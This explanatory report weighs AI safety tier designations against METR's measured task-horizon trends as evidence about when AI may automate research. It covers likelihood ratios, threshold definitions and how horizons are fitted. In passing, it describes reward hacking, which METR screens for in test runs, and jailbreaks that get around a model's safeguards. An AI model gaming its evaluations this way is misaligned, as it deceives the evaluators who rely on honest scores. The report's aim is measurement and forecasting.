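# Safety tier designations and measured capability trends as evidence about AI timelines

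## What counts as a signpost for AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level of ability, such as doing the work of AI researchers without human help. Nobody can check such a forecast until its date arrives, so forecasters look for earlier signs. Two kinds regularly appear in public. AI developers announce that a new model has reached a safety tier, a level in the company's risk policy that requires stated safeguards once a model has, or may have, a dangerous capability. Independent research groups measure what each new model can do and plot the results over time. Because these signs are produced so differently, it takes some care to work out what each implies about how close the milestone is.

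### Forecasts and milestones

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. People usually quote a single year from it, which leaves out most of the information. Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* discusses Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. At the time, he was forecasting when AI would equal or beat the best human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work. His distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to after 2050. The essay's author has a median of 2038 for a slightly different milestone, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

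The choice of milestone can shift an AI forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Some are based on ability, such as the review's own definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap makes sense, since full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them, but some of it probably comes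 from the wording of the question. Because the milestones differ, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Automated AI research gets special attention among the milestones. If AI systems did most of the work of building better AI systems, later progress could come much faster, which would bring forward the dates of all the other milestones.

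### Why forecasters watch for earlier signs

Since none of these milestones has clearly arrived, nobody has a track record of predicting them. Forecasters can still estimate timelines without any signs. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains a model by Tom Davidson that treats the attempt to build AGI as a series of trials, all failures so far, and estimates the chance that the next ones succeed. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that it had not yet been built. He deliberately set aside what current systems can do, so no test result could have changed the figure.

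Most forecasters want a measure that can change over time, and the one they use most is the task horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model is expected to complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The research group METR publishes these estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected a model to reach eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of accurate predictions, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The institute also asked for a forecast that could be checked within months, the length of the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, and all three groups gave medians between 3 and 4 hours.

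Measurements of this kind change forecasts about the larger milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, after new results came in, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the task horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. The new measurements explain only part of Kokotajlo's change. He also lowered the horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Over the course of 2025, however, both forecasters had moved their AGI dates later, according to *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines, 2023-2026*.

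### The likelihood ratio

A signpost is an observable event or measurement whose likelihood differs between short and long timelines. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the milestone is near than if it is far:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if near) ÷ P(observation, if far)

Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for changing one's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

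Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2029. Then a research group reports that the task horizon has doubled twice in six months. The forecaster judges that such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if automation will happen by that date and a 20% chance if it won't. The first chance is three times the second, so the forecaster multiplies the prior odds by 3. The new odds are 3 to 3, which raises the forecast from 25% to 50%.

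Suppose instead that the forecaster had expected the news either way, with a 90% chance if automation is near and 75% if it is far. The ratio is only 1.2, so the news raises the forecast from 25% to about 29%. If the news had failed to come, the ratio would have been 10% over 25%, or 0.4, and the forecast would have dropped to about 12%. An event that is expected either way is therefore stronger evidence when it fails to happen than when it happens. AI Futures Project reason this way about staff at AI companies who predict automated research soon. If no one at the companies believed that an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do believe it must be at least weak evidence that it is possible.

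Settling the ratios before the news arrives helps because people can easily decide afterwards that whatever happened was what their own view implied. Intelligence analysts use a technique for this that the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* calls *Indicators or Signposts of Change*. They list the events they would expect to see if each competing hypothesis were true, then check the lists as time passes. The technique is partly meant to replace personal disputes with a check against shared criteria. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey that applied a similar idea to AI. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would predict about the speed of AI progress and its effects on society if they saw certain hypothetical results.

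A case from November 2026 shows how the rule applies to a full distribution. METR had estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. They updated by keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate. Futures in which automation came early were much more likely to match. In the futures they kept, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff was February 2027. When they also required a match with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later again,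 because growth between the two points was slower than in most of those futures.

The result may be unreliable. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A model that assigned less than 4% probability to what then happened may also be wrong in ways that filtering cannot fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. Likelihood ratios always depend on a model of how AI develops, so two careful people can update their timelines by different amounts after seeing the same measurement.

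### Designations and trends

A designation is a developer's announcement that it is treating a model as being at a given safety tier. It is a discrete decision that the company makes under its own policy, and it triggers safeguards. For example, Anthropic announced AI Safety Level 3 protections for the model Claude Opus 4, which target theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required these protections if the model reached the relevant capability threshold (the written description of the dangerous capability) or if the company could not yet say that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections, but it applied them anyway, partly to test and refine them early, and kept open the option of removing them later. A precautionary designation is one, like this, that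 a company makes because it cannot rule out the dangerous capability.

A trend is a series of measurements on a continuous scale. It gains a point each time someone tests a new model, without a research group having to decide that the model has reached a particular level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with some sign of faster doubling in later data. Other trends use a benchmark index, which combines the scores from many tests into one.

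Developers built safety tiers to manage risk, not to date future progress, and a good rule for managing risk can be a bad one for dating progress. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that missing a danger would do a hundred times as much harm to a company and the public as adding unnecessary safeguards. Then the company should add the safeguards as soon as the chance of danger passes 1%. That policy is sensible, but an outsider who concludes from the announcement that the model probably has the dangerous capability has misunderstood it. If safeguards became cheaper, the company should designate models even earlier, with no change in AI. In addition, the frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind respond to specific dangerous capabilities rather than to general intelligence, as Sarma and colleagues point out. A model might become useful to a weapons maker long before it can run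 a research programme.

Capability trends are also hard to translate into timelines. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit "huge weaknesses" in using the task horizon to predict automated coding. It is unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They have since added other evidence, including how much AI speeds up software engineers and how much revenue it brings in. A forecaster can still extrapolate a trend, whereas a designation provides only a date and a tier name.

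### Four criteria for comparing signals

This report compares the two kinds of signal on four properties. Timeliness is how soon a signal becomes public after the capability it reflects first exists. Resolution is the smallest difference in capability that the signal can reliably show. Manipulability is how far an interested party can change the signal without changing the capability. Legibility is how accurately a non-specialist can interpret the signal.

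A storm warning and a barometer differ on all four. If the air pressure over a coastal town starts to fall at noon, a barometer shows the fall within minutes. The weather office issues its warning at 4 p.m., after the staff have compared their readings and agreed on the wording, so the barometer is more timely. It also has finer resolution, since its owner can tell 1,002 hectopascals from 1,001. The warning is either on or off, so it doesn't distinguish a gale just below the official limit from a calm afternoon.

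The storm warning is easier to manipulate than the barometer reading. The mayor might press the weather office to delay a warning until the holiday crowds have gone home, or staff embarrassed by missing an earlier storm might issue one at the slightest doubt, even though the weather is the same in either case. The barometer's owner can also manipulate its reading, but only slightly, since carrying it up three flights of stairs lowers the reading by about one hectopascal. The warning is more legible, because everyone in town knows it means they should bring the boats in, while hardly anyone knows what a reading of 1,001 means. But residents who think the warning means a storm is certain have misread it, because the office issues one whenever a storm is likely enough to justify the trouble.

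A signal can do well on all four and still add nothing to a forecast, for example if it promptly and precisely measures a capability that has little to do with the milestone. Chess is the classic case. A computer's results against grandmasters are public at once, show fine differences in strength, and are hard to fake, and anyone can understand a win over the world champion. The forum post *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, written in the GPT-4 era, recalls that people once used chess as a stand-in for thinking. Then a search procedure with some rules of thumb turned out to play very well without any general reasoning. A win at chess was about equally likely whether general AI was near or far off, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

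The other way is for the forecaster to know it already. The invented forecaster above went from 25% to 50% after the report on the task horizon. Suppose the developer announces a designation a week later, based on the same test results. Multiplying by 3 again would make the odds 3 to 1 and the forecast 75%, but it would count the same evidence twice. The right ratio is the one that remains after accounting for everything already known, which here is 1. A signal's incremental information is what it adds to the other available evidence. A resident who had seen every reading the weather office used would learn nothing about the weather from the warning, unless the office also had a satellite picture it had not shared.

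## How a developer decides that a model has reached a safety tier

AI developers have evidence that outsiders lack. They test models before release, often in versions the public never gets to use, and ask specialists to attempt dangerous tasks with them. How much of this evidence an outsider can infer from a safety tier designation depends on what the company does between writing its policy and announcing the designation.

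### Three sets of tiers

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards, in September 2023. Under ASL-2, the baseline, the company trains models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guards them against opportunistic theft. It designed ASL-3 to hold off sophisticated non-state attackers. The labels at first applied to the models as well, but since October 2024 they have covered only the safeguards, so "ASL-3 model" is now loose shorthand for a model that the company protects to the ASL-3 standard.

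Anthropic still uses the ASL labels, but only for the protections on existing models. For future models, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, now describes dangerous capabilities directly, because the company found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Forecasters waiting for Anthropic to announce ASL-4 may therefore never see it, however capable its models become. Two of the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's recent system cards (the reports on tests and safeguards published with each model) call them CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of such weapon. Another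 threshold covers AI systems that are in a position to commit serious sabotage.

The remaining threshold, for automated research and development, is the closest to the milestones in timeline forecasts. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it crossed if the rate of AI progress doubled, automation plausibly caused much of the doubling, and progress seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding standard. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would have to bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

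The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High level for capabilities that significantly increase an existing danger and a Critical level for those that create a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

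OpenAI's self-improvement levels are directly relevant to timelines. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One way to show this would be for models to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months.

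Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, uses Critical Capability Levels. Each describes an ability that could lead to severe harm without extra protection. The company sets alert thresholds on its tests below these levels so that it can prepare before a model becomes dangerous. An alert therefore suggests that one of the next models could reach the critical level.

### Writing the threshold and running the tests

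A company uses judgment, not measurement, to decide which harm a threshold should cover, who might cause it and how much help from a model would be too much. For Claude Opus 4, the relevant threshold was "CBRN-3", short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model would reach it if it could significantly assist people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons, though "significantly" has no unit of measurement.

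Anthropic has since added detail to some of its definitions. CB-2 now describes the well-funded team as having millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. The team would otherwise need experts who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. These details make the question clearer, but they don't include a test score.

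Anthropic left the scores out on purpose. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new risks or be much stricter than the threshold. Instead, staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Because the burden of proof is on showing that the model is safe, ambiguous results lead to more safeguards.

The tests have to be indirect, because no one can responsibly ask a novice to build a weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes trials of how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, red-teaming in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the models, and a set of automated tests. Three of the automated tests were still in use in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model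 with stricter and looser safeguards, gives both the scores and the thresholds above which the company considers a score notable.

| Test | Notable result | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
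| DNA designs that evade safety screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

The model scored more than two and a half times the experts' average on the virology questions, but Anthropic concluded only that the model's capabilities "may" cross the CB-1 threshold. This caution is reasonable because answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. The company also plans to drop the DNA test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell. For some tests, it used a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was.

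Human trials come closer to the real danger, but their results are harder to combine. Experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's experience can change the overall result.

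In another trial, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that the model can make up for a good deal of missing expertise, at least in planning and with a skilled operator.

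### Judgement, sign-off and announcement

No formula combines these results into a tier, so staff have to judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model has crossed the threshold or is safely below it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

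The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up a bit since the last model, and then decides by "vibes" whether the increase crosses a threshold. He thinks this usually produces good decisions, but he disagrees with the decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the automated research threshold, because METR had just estimated that AI research at Anthropic was going almost twice as fast as before.

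Senior executives make the final decision. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report, a review of the company's models that it publishes every three to six months. After colleagues have commented, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At both companies, the people who sign off judge whether an argument about the model is good enough to act on,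 without measuring the model again themselves.

The company must also decide whether its safeguards are strong enough, separately from judging what the model can do. The safeguards can change while the model stays at the same tier. The company then chooses what to announce, and it has good reason to withhold some details. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the launch of Claude Opus 4, omits the details of the attacks the company considered most likely, to avoid suggesting them to potential attackers. Because of such omissions, outsiders usually can't repeat the company's reasoning to check whether it leads to the same tier.

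### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for the baseline safeguards. But the model had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected future models to be near or over the threshold soon. It therefore decided to give its next, most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary.

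The tests of Opus 4 then gave Anthropic a second reason. Anthropic found that it was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, including acquiring viruses. It was also better at using tools and working through a series of steps, and its behaviour in sessions with experts was more worrying. Some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried before. Anthropic didn't include scores for these findings in the activation report, so readers could not tell how big the improvement was or how far the model was from the threshold.

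When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections but was still testing whether the model needed the less strict ASL-3 protections. The company explained that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

Anthropic put the safeguards in place whether or not the model turned out to have reached the tier. It added classifiers, which are language models that monitor conversations and block certain information, at first only about biological weapons. It offered rewards to people who reported universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get around a model's protections. It also added more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Another limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems,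 which would slow a thief copying the weights because the file is very large.

The label "ASL-3" gave forecasters little new information, because Anthropic had already decided to protect its next top model. The designation was therefore likely even if the tests turned out to be unremarkable, which pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. Most of what was new to an outsider came from the comparisons between models. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 at about the same time and found only modest gains, which did not approach the threshold, so the tests could distinguish between models.

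### Finding that a threshold is met, and acting as if it were

A developer may apply the same safeguards whether it has found a dangerous capability in a model or only fears that the model has one. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but says it has found the capability only when the chance is above 90%. A model at 12% and a model at 95% would get the same safeguards and the same tier. If the developer's estimates are accurate, an observer who infers from the tier that a model has crossed the threshold will be wrong about 88% of models like the first.

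It can be hard to tell whether a company is reporting a finding or taking a precaution. Someone who read only the summary of Anthropic's September system card would come away more certain than the people who ran the tests. In the summary, Anthropic writes that it judges Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities, which sounds like a finding. In the detailed section, it writes that it is difficult to be fully confident, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models as having reached CB-1.

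Anthropic notes in the same card that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This makes sense for a company with limited staff, because the answer would no longer change what it does. But a precautionary designation may then stay precautionary permanently. Sixteen months after the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic was still using cautious language about a much more capable model and a threshold with similar wording.

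Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, the lower biology threshold, but not CB-2, the higher one. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly on the tests from Mythos 5.1, another model from autumn 2026, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Mythos 5.1 produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would be likely to catch, so a team using it would probably still need an expert to check its work.

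Anthropic also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November, had not crossed CB-2. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, teams had 16 hours to complete research tasks with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in the other. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but overrated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but doubts that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

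Anthropic handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. Being unable to rule out CBRN-3 was enough for a designation with Opus 4, but Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 even though it held that judgement "with some uncertainty". The uncertainty may well have been smaller for Mythos 5.1, but no published figure allows a comparison. Anthropic also gave the public versions of these models expanded safeguards that restrict some legitimate but risky biology research. This is close to what its policy prescribes for CB-2, so an observer who guessed the tier from the safeguards would probably have guessed too high.

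### What a designation leaves out

A tier does not show how far a model is above or below the threshold. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 in July 2026, and later did the same with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also has the label. Yet the models under the label differ. Graders estimated that the reports written with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 working days to reproduce without it. The estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 15 days, almost 80% higher, but this did not change the CB-2 decision. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed it. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell how much higher the estimate could go before the decision changed.

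A tier decision also leaves out abilities outside the named risk. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance on a task that involved training a small language model efficiently. That improvement matters far more for forecasting automated AI research than whether the model can plan experiments on viruses, yet the biology decision was the same as for the earlier model. A company could also train a model on more biology data and have it cross CB-2 without getting any better at AI research.

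Finally, a designation doesn't include an estimate of when the next tier will be needed. When Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4, it did not estimate when a later model might need it. Its most useful statement about timing came earlier, when it judged Sonnet 3.7 to be below the ASL-3 threshold and did not raise the tier, but warned that future models would soon be close to or over that threshold. The warning proved accurate within months.

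## How task horizons and benchmark indices are measured

Unlike safety tiers, continuous measurements can show how far apart models are in capability and how fast they are improving. A task horizon measures capability in hours of skilled human work, while a benchmark index places it on an abstract scale.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the task horizon because ordinary benchmarks were hard to compare. Models were solving new tests faster and faster, and a test that suits a 2025 model is useless for measuring GPT-2 (2019), which would fail all of it. The task horizon uses human working time, which applies to a three-second task as well as to an eight-hour one.

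### Timing people, then models

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Scoring is automatic, so METR can include only tasks with results that a program can check.

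METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of very slow attempts. For times of 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric mean is one hour (the square root of 30 × 120 is 60), while the ordinary average is 75 minutes.

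METR estimates how long a task takes humans when it has no reliable measured time. Estimates are common for long tasks because paying several experts to spend days on each one is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or longer, only five of which had measured human times.

The people METR hires get roughly the same instructions as the model and know nothing about the project beforehand. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the staff who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a new freelancer two hours, but someone who already knows the project might finish it in twenty minutes.

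METR then connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Staff choose the scaffold and fix technical problems using a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main suite (the 2025 paper used eight runs). Next they check for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score without doing the task. According to METR, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and change the scores where necessary. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at about the level that people reach.

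### From success rates to a horizon

METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate for the model. It fits this curve to them:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

P(success) is the model's chance of completing a task, and t is the task's human time. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results, where h is the model's 50% task horizon and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, log h − log t is zero and σ(0) is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. METR calculates the 80% horizon as the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

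The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The curve becomes a straight line on that scale, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by the same amount.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, can serve as an example. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours. Take its 80% horizon to be 70 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. A 50% chance means even odds, with a logarithm of 0. So the log-odds fall by 1.39 between 70 minutes and 12 hours. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, or 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, which is 3.36 doublings. The slope is therefore:

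1.39 ÷ 3.36 ≈ 0.41 in log-odds per doubling of task length

A one-hour task is 3.58 doublings shorter than a 12-hour one, so its log-odds of success are 3.58 × 0.412 ≈ 1.48. The probability of success is therefore σ(1.48) ≈ 81%. The same calculation works for tasks of any length.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
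| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

Cotra, who works at METR, published the 12-hour figure two days after METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so it should include the correction. It is still a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 80% horizon is unusually short, at about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio here were six, the 80% horizon would be two hours and the predicted success rate on a one-hour task would rise to 87%, so the prediction doesn't depend very heavily on the 80% horizon.

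The raw results are a better check. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. For a 16-hour task, the curve gives a success rate of about 46%. If runs were independent at that rate, six runs would produce at least one success on 97% of tasks and six successes on only 1%. Opus 4.6 solved fewer tasks at least once (74%) than this predicts, but many more reliably (21%). The average is about right, but the model can do some long tasks nearly every time and others never. Similarly, METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

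### The trend line and the doubling time

To get a trend, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line:

log(horizon) = a + b × release date

The slope b is the growth rate, and the doubling time is log 2 ÷ b. METR first announced the seven-month doubling time in March 2025. The trend started with GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which was above the trend line and a possible sign that progress was speeding up.

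METR trusts the slope more than any single horizon. If the suite contains easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line without making it steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the slope by varying how the analysis treats the human times. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger people, which would make the times for long tasks too short and mean that AI has progressed faster than the chart shows.

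The starting date matters more. Using the January 2026 suite (which also raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes), METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend since 2019 expects the horizon to grow less than fourfold a year, compared with about seventeenfold using the trend since 2024.

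METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length is equally hard, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be the same size of improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct.

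This probably explains part of the acceleration. On the January suite, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of 60 minutes, so the leading models passed through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. Their horizons would have grown quickly in those years even if underlying ability improved at a steady rate. But later models have horizons far beyond 30 minutes, so the easy stretch can't explain fast growth since then.

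### METR's November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier doubling time of seven months.

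The assumed doubling time makes a large difference to extrapolations. A working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, is about two doublings beyond a 40-hour week. Those doublings would take more than 14 months at seven months each, but only seven and a half months at 3.6 months each, reaching a one-month horizon by mid-2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

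Individual forecasts have been wrong in both directions, though. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and in March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is close to the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below the March guess, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

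The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. METR also added more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

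One likely reason for the difference is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. The task horizon mostly measures work that suits this training. If judgement improves more slowly, the trend will make automated research look closer than it is, because research also requires judgement.

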